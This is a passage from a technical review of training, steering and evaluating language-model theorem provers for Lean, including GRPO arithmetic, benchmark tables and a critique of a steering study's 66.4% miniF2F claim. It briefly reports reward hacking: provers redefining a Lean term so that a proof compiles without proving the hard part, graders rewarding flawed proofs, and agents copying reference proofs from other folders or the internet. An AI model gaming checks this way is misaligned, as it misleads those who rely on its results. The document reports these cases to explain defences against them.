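On miniF2F's 244 test problems, the largest dataset added only two solved problems, probably because the model was already proficient in Lean. Adding the thoughts led to eight more. The two rounds of expert iteration added three and two. Those gains alone could be luck, but the Mathlib score also rose. As a control, Lin and colleagues ran expert iteration on tactics without thoughts, and that model reached only 30.7%. Much of the gain therefore came from reasoning before each step.

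The thoughts don't have to be correct. In one example, the thought contains an arithmetic error, but the proof still works because the next tactic makes Lean do the calculation.

### Reinforcement learning with a checker

Expert iteration throws failed attempts away. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses them too, by making the tokens in failed attempts less likely. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, a checker gives attempt i a reward r_i, and the program computes the attempt's advantage, which says how much better it did than the rest of its group:

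A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose Lean accepts the first of four proofs and rejects the others, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. The successful proof has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each failed proof has an advantage of −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes every token of the successful proof more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

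If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The reward function in the sample code for *LeanDojo-v2*, evidently a placeholder, returns 1 for every attempt, so a model trained with it using GRPO would learn nothing.

Large updates could wreck the model, so GRPO limits them. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. For each token, the program maximises

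min(ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i)

where clip keeps ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, once a token in a successful proof has become 20% more likely, that attempt stops pushing it up. Many versions also penalise the model for drifting away from where it started.

Leang and colleagues removed that penalty to encourage exploration. They sampled eight proofs per problem and gave a reward of 1 only if the proof compiled and matched the required statement. They used only problems where one to five of the eight attempts succeeded. Rare successes count for more. If one attempt succeeds, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. If five succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.77 and each failure has −1.29. RL added only modest gains, which they attribute to the quality of the SFT data having left the model little to improve.

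The reward is also coarse. If a proof has nineteen good tactics and one bad one, all twenty get the same negative advantage. Jiang and colleagues describe a remedy called process-verified RL, in which Lean identifies which tactics were valid and where the proof first failed. Some theorems are too hard to give any signal, so DeepSeek-Prover-V2 splits them into subgoals. Its developers used these decompositions to build training examples before starting RL.

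### Low-rank updates

All these methods can either update every weight or train only a LoRA correction, which adds a product BA to a frozen weight matrix W. In the earlier example of a rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so there are 2 × 32,768 = 65,536 numbers to train. Training usually starts with B set to zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

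When a hidden state x enters the matrix, A reduces it to eight numbers. B has eight columns, each a direction in the output, and the eight numbers set how much of each direction to add. The correction therefore depends on the token, unlike a plain steering vector. Even a rank-1 correction, which has only one direction, can add a lot of it to one token and none to the next.

Correcting four such matrices in each of 32 layers takes 128 × 65,536, or about 8.4 million, trainable numbers. That is about 2,000 times as many as a steering vector at one layer has.

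Leang and colleagues used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning, whereas earlier open provers had updated all the weights. For GRPO, they switched to updating all the weights because training with LoRA had been unstable.

### When a model grades the proof

SFT works the same way on proofs in ordinary language as on Lean proofs. RL on ordinary-language proofs needs a second model to score each attempt, given the problem and perhaps a marking scheme. GRPO can use this score in place of the result of Lean's check without changing its formula.

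The main risk is that the grader accepts a wrong proof. Suppose all four attempts in a group contain a gap, and the grader misses the one in the first attempt. The rewards are again 1, 0, 0 and 0, but now the advantage of 1.73 goes to a flawed proof. If the grader tends to miss the same kind of gap, training will teach the model to write more proofs with that kind of gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore warn against treating a model's critique as equivalent to a proof assistant's check.

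Repeating a grader's check helps only with some errors. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to check informal proofs while solving a problem, rather than for training, and accepts a proof only if it passes three separate checks. If a grader misses an error 30% of the time at random, three checks reduce that to 2.7%. But repeated checks probably won't catch an error that the grader misses because the argument is too difficult for it.

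A grader can also give partial credit, whereas Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. If the grader scores four attempts 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the advantages are about 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so training somewhat reinforces the nearly correct proof. The grader can also judge arguments in areas of mathematics where nobody has yet written the necessary definitions in Lean.

A proof checker's reward also has loopholes if it depends only on whether the file compiles. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, gives the example of IsGreatest, which in Lean means that a number belongs to a set and that nothing in the set exceeds it. A prover could redefine the term to mean only that the number belongs to the set. The theorem would look unchanged, but the prover would no longer have to show that nothing in the set exceeds the number,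 which is the hard part. A program can block this by comparing the definitions with the originals and listing the axioms the proof uses, but no similar check exists for a gap in an informal argument.

With reasoning traces, developers often reward only a correct final answer and don't grade the steps. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) describes this as a recent way of training reasoning models, which leaves the model to find its own route to the answer. An invalid argument that happens to reach the right answer therefore receives the full reward.

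### What fine-tuned provers reach

Most well-known fine-tuned provers combine these methods. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses SFT on decomposed theorems followed by RL, and Kimina-Prover applies RL to a model that reasons before and during the formal proof. Goedel-Prover-V2 combines expert iteration with RL and can revise a proof based on Lean's error messages. BFS-Prover-V2 writes one tactic at a time and searches over the resulting proof states. Seed-Prover repeatedly refines whole proofs using Lean's feedback.

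The miniF2F scores below come mainly from the survey by Jiang and colleagues, with additions from Leang and colleagues and Kripner and Straka.

| Prover | Parameters | Search budget per theorem | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Preview | 72B | 8,192 attempts | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671B | 32 attempts | 82.4% |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4B | 32 attempts | 86.1% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 | 32B | tree search | 86.1% |
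| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671B | 8,192 attempts | 88.9% |
| Kimina-Prover with RL at test time | 72B | up to about 42,000 attempts | 92.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32B | 1,024 attempts | 92.6% |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 32B | repeated attempts, no self-correction | 93.0% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner | 32B + planner | tree search | 95.1% |
| Seed-Prover | undisclosed | nested rounds of refinement, total undisclosed | 99.6% |

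In the two rows for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the same weights solved about 16 more problems when given 256 times as many attempts, so the gain came from search alone. Budgets elsewhere in the table differ so much that small gaps, such as the 32-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover's one-problem lead over Goedel-Prover-V2, mean little. Size is also a poor guide to performance. With 32 attempts each, the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover beat a model about 167 times as large.

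Some of these scores may depend on familiarity with the test. Leang and colleagues rewrote miniF2F problems, for example by generalising or reformulating them, and every prover they tested did worse on the new versions. A generalised problem may be harder, so familiarity is not the only possible explanation.

The provers' scores differ more on PutnamBench. When Tsoukalas and colleagues released it in 2024, the methods they tried proved less than 1% of the theorems between them. The current Lean version has 672 problems, of which the larger Pythagoras-Prover solved 93. Seed-Prover 1.5, trained with RL to use Lean and other tools during a proof, solved 581.

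### General models with Lean tools

A general-purpose model can also work in Lean without fine-tuning for the task. An agent program lets the model write a proof, run Lean, read the errors and try again. The program usually lets the model search Mathlib too.

In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) added these parts one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 PutnamBench problems. Independent attempts without feedback solved few problems, and extra attempts helped little. Letting the model revise its proof after reading Lean's errors gave the largest improvement. Memory gave the next largest, and worked best when the model kept its own notes on what had failed. Library search helped less. They observe that a few years ago general models wrote Lean so badly that fine-tuning was often necessary, and that recent models have largely closed this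 gap.

Planning in ordinary language can matter as much as the Lean tools. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a similar set of tools and tested it on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. It solved 4 with those tools alone, and 11 when it could also call an informal prover, based on Gemini 3 Pro, that first writes and checks a proof in ordinary language. They solved the remaining problem by handing its key lemma to a separate agent. The budget was about $50 for most problems but $1,000 for that one. The competition took place in December 2025, after Claude Opus 4.5 was released, so the model could not have memorised the solutions.

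By autumn 2026, general-purpose models had solved every problem in PutnamBench. Claude Opus 5 solved all 672 when Lwin gave it Lean tools and had a second session of the same model review each proof. The median problem took seven compilations. The table compares this result with others that Lwin lists and with the Pythagoras-Prover result. Dollar figures are averages per problem.

| System | Model that writes the proofs | Reported effort | Solved |
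|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover | fine-tuned prover, 32B | repeated attempts | 93 |
| Minimal agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 revisions, $12.60 | 365 |
| Hilbert | fine-tuned prover guided by a general model | about 1,840 attempts | 462 of 660 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | fine-tuned prover with tools | 10 GPU-days | 581 |
| Humanfia | GPT-5.6 Sol | $44.50 | 672 |
| NEAR AI | DeepSeek V4 | $0.17 | 672 |
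| FORALL-LEAN-AGENT | Claude Opus 5 | $4.72 | 672 |

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* also solved all 672, at about $74 each, but the company has not published how the system works.

The systems with these full scores were given the answer in advance for every problem that asks for one. About 60% of Putnam problems do, and finding the answer can be the hardest part, according to Tsoukalas and colleagues. But *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists one system, Midas Prover, that solved all 672 problems without being given the answers.

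Leaked solutions are a more serious concern. In earlier evaluations, Lwin found agents copying reference proofs from other folders or the internet, and then blocked both routes. A model may still have seen some of the solutions in training.

General models do well on software verification too. With Lean's compiler and library search, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of Yao's 423 tasks, which ask for a program and a proof that it meets its specification. Lwin reports that on 100 other verification tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99 in an ordinary coding agent at low effort, while Aristotle, a specialised prover, solved 69. The two had different budgets and context.

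These results don't show that training on proofs is useless, since the general models are much newer than most of the fine-tuned provers and probably much larger. Among systems from around the end of 2025, the fine-tuned Seed-Prover 1.5 was well ahead of the minimal agent with Claude Opus 4.5, although it may have used far more computation. "General" also means only that the people who built the agent did no further training. The company behind the model may have trained it on a great deal of Lean. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 11.9% of miniF2F in one attempt, so later models must have learned to write Lean in training.

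These results also don't show how steering compares with fine-tuning on the same model. Outside researchers can't test that on Claude or GPT, because the companies don't give them access to the hidden states. They have to use models whose weights they can download, and most choose small ones.

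## Choosing the layer and strength on held-out problems

A researcher using a steering vector has to choose the layer, strength, tokens and sign with which to add it. No combination works by default, so researchers usually try many and keep the best, which makes it easy to mistake luck for an improvement. The same is true when choosing fine-tuning settings.

### Why a vector has no default setting

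The effect of α depends on the length of the steering vector. Suppose the hidden states at some layer have length 200. A vector of length 10 needs α = 4 to shift them by a fifth of their length, while the same vector rescaled to length 1 needs α = 40. Standard PCA returns a vector of length 1, so Højer and colleagues scaled theirs up to match the hidden states. Another solution is to state the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model's prose between calm and stormy seas, used shifts of 5% to 50%.

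The right sign for the strength α depends on the order of subtraction used to compute the vector, and the wrong sign can hurt performance. Zhuang and colleagues tested a range of strengths for SEAL's vector on MATH500, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. In their version, a positive α adds reflection and a negative α removes it.

| α | −100 | −50 | −20 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
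| Accuracy (%) | 42.6 | 34.8 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 3.8 |

Accuracy was still rising at −100, the most negative strength in the sweep, so a more negative one might have done better. The model also solved five more problems at −1 than without steering, and four more at 1. The vector is unlikely to help in both directions, so these gains probably reflect how much the score varies when almost any small edit to the hidden states changes the text.

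The best layer can depend on the steering method as well as the model. *COLD-Steer* (2026) describes two variants of one method, one that usually worked better near the end of the model and one that worked better in the middle. The best strength can also depend on which tokens are steered, because adding a vector at every token changes the hidden states much more overall than adding it only at blank lines.

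Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain mathematically why more strength eventually stops helping. They analyse a simplified model that scores tokens directly from the steered state. If a token z has probability p(z) without steering, its steered probability is proportional to

p(z) · e^(α·M(z))

Here M(z) measures how much more likely z is after texts with the wanted property than after texts without it. A token becomes more likely as long as its M(z) is above the average for all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. But steering also raises that average, so most tokens that gain at first later decline, and only those with the highest M(z) keep gaining.

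The earlier three-token example behaves this way. Token A's probability rises from 26% without steering to 45% at α = 1.5, then falls back to 26% at α = 3. At that strength, token C, which gains most from the vector, has a probability of 71%.

In a real transformer, very strong steering also removes most of the prompt's influence on the output. The model rescales the final hidden state to a standard size before it scores tokens, so once αv is much larger than the rest of the state, the rescaled state points in almost the same direction as v. At α = 200, a vector for mathematics put words like "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean" among the ten most likely next tokens, but a model steered this strongly can't follow an argument.

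Taimeskhanov and colleagues also show that, for small α, steering in either direction increases the model's average prediction error on ordinary text in proportion to α², so doubling a small strength makes the increase about four times as large. They found the predicted U-shaped curve in real language models too. Because the error is averaged over general text, accuracy on mathematics can still improve. In the personality experiments of *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the wanted trait was strongest at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while the text became steadily less coherent as strength increased.

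### Rules of thumb, sweeps and shortcuts

Choosing a layer by a rule about depth takes the least compute because it requires no search, but it may miss a better layer. Højer and colleagues used the middle layer, and Zhuang and colleagues steered at layer 20 of 28. Kirtania and Iyer also used a rule for their Lean provers, which the next section describes.

A full sweep tries every combination of layer and strength. The *Typhoon* experiments covered 28 layers and 8 strengths, or 224 settings. With 60 development problems, a sweep of that size would require 13,440 solutions, and changing the model or the vector would mean repeating the sweep.

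A shortcut is to look for the layer where the two sets of hidden states differ most clearly. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this with the discriminability index, d′. To compute it, a researcher projects every recorded state onto the line through the two averages and rescales the line so that the averages lie at −1 and 1. Then

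d′ = 2 / s

where s is the typical standard deviation within each set. If s is 0.65, d′ is about 3.1 and the sets barely overlap. If s is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. The calculation uses only states that the researcher has already recorded to build the vector.

Braun and colleagues used d′ to predict which behaviours would be easy to steer. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used it to choose layers. They tested five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A full sweep took 110 runs (22 layers at 5 strengths each), while testing only the layer with the highest d′ took 5 and testing the top three took 15. The table shows the share of the full sweep's improvement that each shortcut achieved, as a median over models and behaviours.

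| Hidden state used to build the vector | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: the answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text: average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text: last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text: last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The shortcut was least reliable for vectors built from the last token of a response, and many reasoning vectors are built from the last token of a worked solution. None of the five behaviours was reasoning, and a layer could have a high d′ just because one set of reasoning texts is longer than the other.

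Hundia and colleagues also required more than 28 of each setting's 32 development responses to be fluent, because the model that judges the responses can mistake gibberish for a hallucination. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a similar constraint when choosing the strength. They propose finding the strength at which the text breaks down, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

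Other methods adapt the strength to the input. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply at most 100 of the numbers inside the model, each by its own factor, instead of adding a constant. They choose numbers that are consistently higher or consistently lower in good responses than in bad ones. Inputs that produce larger values get larger edits, but the researcher still has to set an overall strength.

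### Three separate sets of problems

A sound experiment uses three sets of problems that don't overlap:

1. An extraction set, for computing the vector.
2. A development set, for comparing settings and choosing one.
3. A test set, for scoring the chosen setting once.

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from 160 MATH500 problems, chose the layer and strength on another 60, and reported accuracy on the remaining 280. When they applied the same settings to AMC and AIME, the gains often did not carry over. For Lean, miniF2F's validation problems can serve as the development set.

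To see why the third set is necessary, suppose a researcher tries 30 settings that have no effect and scores each on 60 problems. The model's true accuracy is 50%. The standard error, roughly the typical gap between a measured score and the true one, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 30 independent scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. The best setting would therefore appear to solve about 63% of problems, a gain of 13 points, but its accuracy on new problems would still be 50%.

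In practice, the scores are correlated, which reduces the gain from luck. All the settings are tested on the same 60 problems, so if these happen to be easy, every score goes up, including the unsteered model's, and no setting gains an advantage. Similar settings, such as α = 1.0 and α = 1.1, also produce many of the same answers, so 30 settings give fewer than 30 separate chances of a lucky score. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.75, the expected gain from luck halves to about 6.6 points, which is still enough to make a useless vector look successful.

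If the researcher reports only the test score, a lucky development score does not inflate the reported result. But a development set of 60 problems can easily favour a mediocre setting over the best one, and the test score will then understate what steering can do. Trying fewer settings reduces the inflation in the best development score. If the scores were independent, the best of 110 useless settings would score about 2.5 standard errors too high on average, and the best of 15 about 1.7.

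### Standard errors and paired comparisons

Test scores are uncertain too. For a model with true accuracy p on n problems, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Test | Problems | Standard error at 50% accuracy | At 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 9.1 points | 7.3 points |
| AMC | 40 | 7.9 points | 6.3 points |
| miniF2F | 244 | 3.2 points | 2.6 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
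| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |

About 95% of measured scores fall within two standard errors of the true value. A model that solves half of all problems of a given kind could therefore score from 44% to 56% on 244 theorems, or from 32% to 68% on 30 AIME problems.

If two models each attempted a different set of 244 theorems, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. Steered and unsteered models usually attempt the same theorems, which allows a more precise, paired comparison. This counts only the theorems that one model proves and the other doesn't.

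Suppose steering lets a model prove 12 new theorems but makes it fail on 4 that it proved before. The net gain is 8 theorems out of 244, or 3.3 points, with a standard error of about √(12 + 4)/244, or 1.6 points. If steering had no real effect, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The result is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. If steering gained 40 theorems and lost 32, the net gain would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 41% of the time. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two accuracy scores alone, so researchers should publish the result for each problem.

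Researchers who test many differences also need a stricter significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction, which *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applies to its main comparisons, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 30 tests, a difference counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 0.17% of the time.

Random sampling adds more variation, because the same model can solve a problem in one run and fail in the next. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed that determines the random draws. They report that scores varied by 5 to 15 points across seeds, with the largest swings on AIME and AMC. Moving a model to different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least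 ten runs on tests this small. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), even two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can differ.

More runs reduce the error from sampling but not the error from having few problems. The seed-to-seed standard deviation for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024 was 4.8 points, so the average of ten runs has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. But that average still covers only 30 problems, which may happen to suit a particular method. Using more problems reduces both errors. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B attempted each problem eight times under each of three seeds. Across the seeds, its average on AIME 2024 ranged from 42.9% to 47.5%, while its average over four contests ranged from 34.0% to 35.3%.

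### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can improve the average result while making many individual inputs worse. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and opinions. They used 40% of each set to compute a vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test it. They measured how steering changed the gap between the scores of the two possible answers. On several sets, steering moved this gap in the wrong direction for almost half the questions.

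Some of this variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the wanted answer was labeled A, and others when it was labeled B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data used to build them. Vectors also tended to work less well when they added new instructions to the prompt, so settings that suit one prompt may not suit another.

Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern on 36 such sets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and the share for individual sets ranged from 3% to 50%. The share was lower when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions and when d′ was high. Vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely from one sample to the next, while those built from 200 to 500 were almost identical.

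These experiments used older models and questions about attitudes, and a small change in the gap between two scores often leaves the chosen answer the same. In mathematics, the equivalent is a problem that the model solves only without steering, like the one where Højer and colleagues' vector introduced an arithmetic error. It would help to know in advance which problems not to steer, but these studies give no dependable way to tell. Hundia and colleagues tried the easier task of judging from the hidden states whether steering had worked on a given response. This was accurate for multiple-choice behaviours with a high d′ but inconsistent for free text.

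### The same standard for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has at least as many settings as steering. With LoRA, trying four learning rates, three ranks and three numbers of epochs (passes over the data) means testing 36 combinations. Developers also save several versions of a model during training. Choosing the version with the best test score inflates the result, just as choosing the best α does, so both methods need a development set.

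Fine-tuning runs with different seeds produce different models, whereas a difference-of-means vector computed from the same texts is always the same. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one LoRA configuration with three seeds on a 35-billion-parameter model. Changing the seed affected the scores more than any change the researchers made to the data or training recipe. The model activates only some of its weights for each token, which may make it unusually sensitive to the seed. Still, a fair comparison with steering should include several training runs, not just several evaluations of one fine-tuned model.

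Hochlehnert and colleagues show how much careful evaluation can change results. They retested published models under the same conditions, running each ten times on AIME. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation across runs for some of these models.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
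| Open-RS1 | RL | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| FastCuRL | RL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | starting model | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
| OpenThinker | SFT on reasoning traces | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 but only 4.7 on AIME 2025, a difference they interpret as overfitting to the older test. Of the RL models built on this 1.5B model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. SFT produced larger gains, which mostly carried over to the newer problems.

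The baseline needs tuning as well. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points in these experiments, so Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing it separately for each model. Steering and fine-tuning also need comparable amounts of tuning. If a researcher tries 110 settings for a steering vector but only one learning rate for fine-tuning, steering has an advantage even when no test problems were used in training or tuning.

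## A direct test in formal theorem proving

Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested steering on models that write Lean proofs and compared it with LoRA fine-tuning on similar data. In their headline result, steering raised one prover's score on miniF2F from 48.2% to 66.4%. Other figures from the same study suggest a much smaller effect on that prover, and possibly none.

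### From a ranking problem to a vector

The idea first appeared in a workshop paper, *Activation Steering in Neural Theorem Provers*, in which Kirtania (2025) observed that a model can often produce the right next tactic but ranks it too low among its candidates. This matters most when the prover tries only a few tactics at each proof state. For example, if each draw has a 5% chance of producing the right tactic, four draws will find it 19% of the time and 32 draws 81%. If steering tripled the chance to 15%, four draws would find it 48% of the time and 32 draws 99%.

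To build the vector, Kirtania and Iyer filtered 10,000 examples from the Lean-STaR data down to about 7,400. They averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompts that include a thought, then subtracted the same average for the prompts with only the proof step.

To choose where to steer, they measured how similarly each layer represented the two kinds of prompt and picked layers where the similarity dipped. Layers that represent the prompts differently are reasonable candidates, but steering there isn't guaranteed to help.

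They set α to 0.8. With an unscaled difference of means, α = 1 would move the average "bare" state onto the average "thought" state, so 0.8 moves it four-fifths of the way, which is a large edit.

The test used three provers with 7 billion parameters each. Llemma and InternLM2 were trained on mathematical text. InternLM2.5-StepProver had already gone through large-scale expert iteration on Lean proofs, so in its case steering came on top of fine-tuning.

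### The reported gains

The table gives the miniF2F scores when the provers sampled their proofs. The last column shows the gain from steering as a number of theorems, out of 244.

| Prover | Unsteered | Steered | Random vector | Theorems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma | 26.6% | 28.1% | 22.7% | 3 or 4 |
| InternLM2 | 28.7% | 32.4% | 21.4% | 9 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 48.2% | 66.4% | 40.3% | about 44 |

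Many steering studies leave out the random-vector control. Here the random vectors lowered all three scores, so the direction of the steering vector matters.

Kirtania and Iyer compare scores with steering to scores with a random vector, which makes steering look better than it is. For InternLM2, the difference is 11 points, but 7 of those come from the random vector making the model worse. Steering improves on the unmodified model by 3.7 points. They also suggest that a model with a random vector still proves theorems because "backup circuits" take over. A simpler explanation is that the random vector was too small to destroy most of the model's ability. Their description of the control doesn't give the vector's length, so it is hard to tell whether this is the reason.

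The gain for Llemma is too small to mean much. The gain for InternLM2 is more interesting, but its reliability depends on how many theorems the model won and lost. Winning 12 and losing 3 would be fairly convincing, while winning 20 and losing 11 would not.

Steering brought InternLM2 to 32.4%, close to what fine-tuning achieved on the same kind of data. Lin and colleagues started from the same score and trained on GPT-4's thoughts. Their model proved one more theorem than the steered model, and a round of expert iteration increased that lead to four. The two studies may not have used the same search budget, so this is only a rough comparison.

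Kirtania and Iyer also report gains with best-first search, where the prover keeps a tree of proof states and always continues from the most promising one. With steering, Llemma scored 26.3% and InternLM2 scored 26.8%. But *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists 26.2% and 30.3% for what appear to be the same two models without steering. Differences in Lean version or search settings could explain some of the discrepancy, but the gains under search may partly reflect a weak baseline.

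### PutnamBench and one proof in Rocq

On the harder PutnamBench problems, steering made almost no difference. With steering, InternLM2.5-StepProver solved 7 of the 657 Lean problems instead of 6, which could easily be due to random sampling. Another prover solved 4 either way.

Kirtania and Iyer make more of a result in Rocq, a different proof assistant formerly called Coq. Without steering, InternLM2.5-StepProver solved none of PutnamBench's 412 Rocq problems. With a vector built entirely from Lean data, it solved one. The problem is to show that every composite number can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1, with x, y and z positive integers. If the number is ab, with a and b both greater than 1, the proof takes x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. The sum is then

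(a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 = ab

The steered model did not prove the same theorem in Lean. Kirtania and Iyer conclude that the vector carries reasoning strategies that don't depend on the proof language. That may be true, but one success in 412 is very weak evidence. An unsteered model that finds this proof in half its runs would produce the same contrast half the time.

### The comparison with LoRA

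Kirtania and Iyer fine-tuned InternLM2 with LoRA at ranks 8 and 32. They trained it on the prompts that include a thought, hoping it would learn to write such thoughts itself. The rank-8 run trained about 1.3 million parameters, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and three passes over the data.

The paper's setup section reports that steering beats LoRA, while its results show LoRA at the higher rank beating steering. Both statements could be true if the first refers only to rank 8, but then the general claim that steering outperforms fine-tuning is wrong even within this study.

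They attribute the poor result at rank 8 to the small number of prompts. If the rank-32 version did better with the same prompts, a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. The learning rate may also have been too low. LoRA usually works best with a rate several times higher than full fine-tuning needs, and 2 × 10⁻⁵ is more typical of full fine-tuning. Three passes at that rate may have changed the rank-8 model very little.

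This comparison can't settle which method is better, because it covers one model with a few thousand examples, and LoRA might have done better with more tuning. If anything, the rank-32 result favours fine-tuning, since LoRA won with little tuning.

### Where does 66.4% come from?

The gain for InternLM2.5-StepProver is by far the largest in the study, and it would be remarkable if it held up. Readers can check both the baseline and the steered result against the miniF2F scores that the prover's developers published.

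Wu and colleagues write a search budget as three numbers, so 2×32×600 means two passes over each theorem, a width of 32 and at most 600 search steps per pass. They used two kinds of search. Best-first search continues from the state that the prover reached through its most probable tactics. Critic-guided search uses a critic, a second model they trained to score how close a state is to a finished proof. Their combined runs split the passes equally between the two.

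The table puts their scores, none of which involve steering, in order with those of Kirtania and Iyer.

| Source | Run | Budget | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | best-first | 1×32×600 | 47.3% ± 1.1 |
| Kirtania and Iyer | unsteered | see text | 48.2% |
| Kirtania and Iyer | layer test, layers 5–13 | 2×32×600 | 49.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | best-first and critic | 2×32×600 | 50.7% ± 1.3 |
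| Kirtania and Iyer | layer test, layers 14–24 | 2×32×600 | 50.8% |
| Kirtania and Iyer | layer test, layers 25–30 | 2×32×600 | 51.6% |
| Kirtania and Iyer | steered, random-vector table | see text | 52.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | best-first | 4×32×600 | 52.6% ± 1.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | best-first | 256×32×600 | 59.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | best-first and critic | 256×32×600 | 65.9% |
| Kirtania and Iyer | steered, headline result | see text | 66.4% |

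The unsteered score of 48.2% is plausible. It is within the range that Wu and colleagues found for one pass, and perhaps slightly low for two. The PutnamBench baseline also matches their result of 6 problems solved out of the 640 available at the time.

The steered score is much harder to believe. Wu and colleagues needed 256 passes and a trained critic to reach 65.9%. If the steered prover reached 66.4% with two passes, adding one vector helped more than a critic and 128 times as much search.

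The budget behind the 66.4% is uncertain. Kirtania and Iyer label their PutnamBench runs with this prover as sampling but give the budget as 2×32×600, a format usually used for tree search. It isn't clear how many complete attempts at each theorem this allowed.

Kirtania and Iyer's own layer test, in which they changed the hidden states in one block of layers at a time, gave scores between 49.5% and 51.6%, far below 66.4%. The developers report about the same scores without steering at the same nominal budget. Part of the gap could come from a difference in method, because the text describes replacing the hidden states with ones recorded on prompts that contain reasoning, whereas steering adds a vector to them. Kirtania and Iyer also conclude from this test that the last layers offer the most leverage, but the best and worst blocks differ by only five theorems, which is too few to rank them.

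In the random-vector table, the steered prover proves 128 theorems (52.4%). The study has gone through several versions since February 2025, so this figure may come from earlier runs.

The number 128 turns up again in a table that sorts the proofs by length:

| Steps in the proof | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 5 | 76 | 83 |
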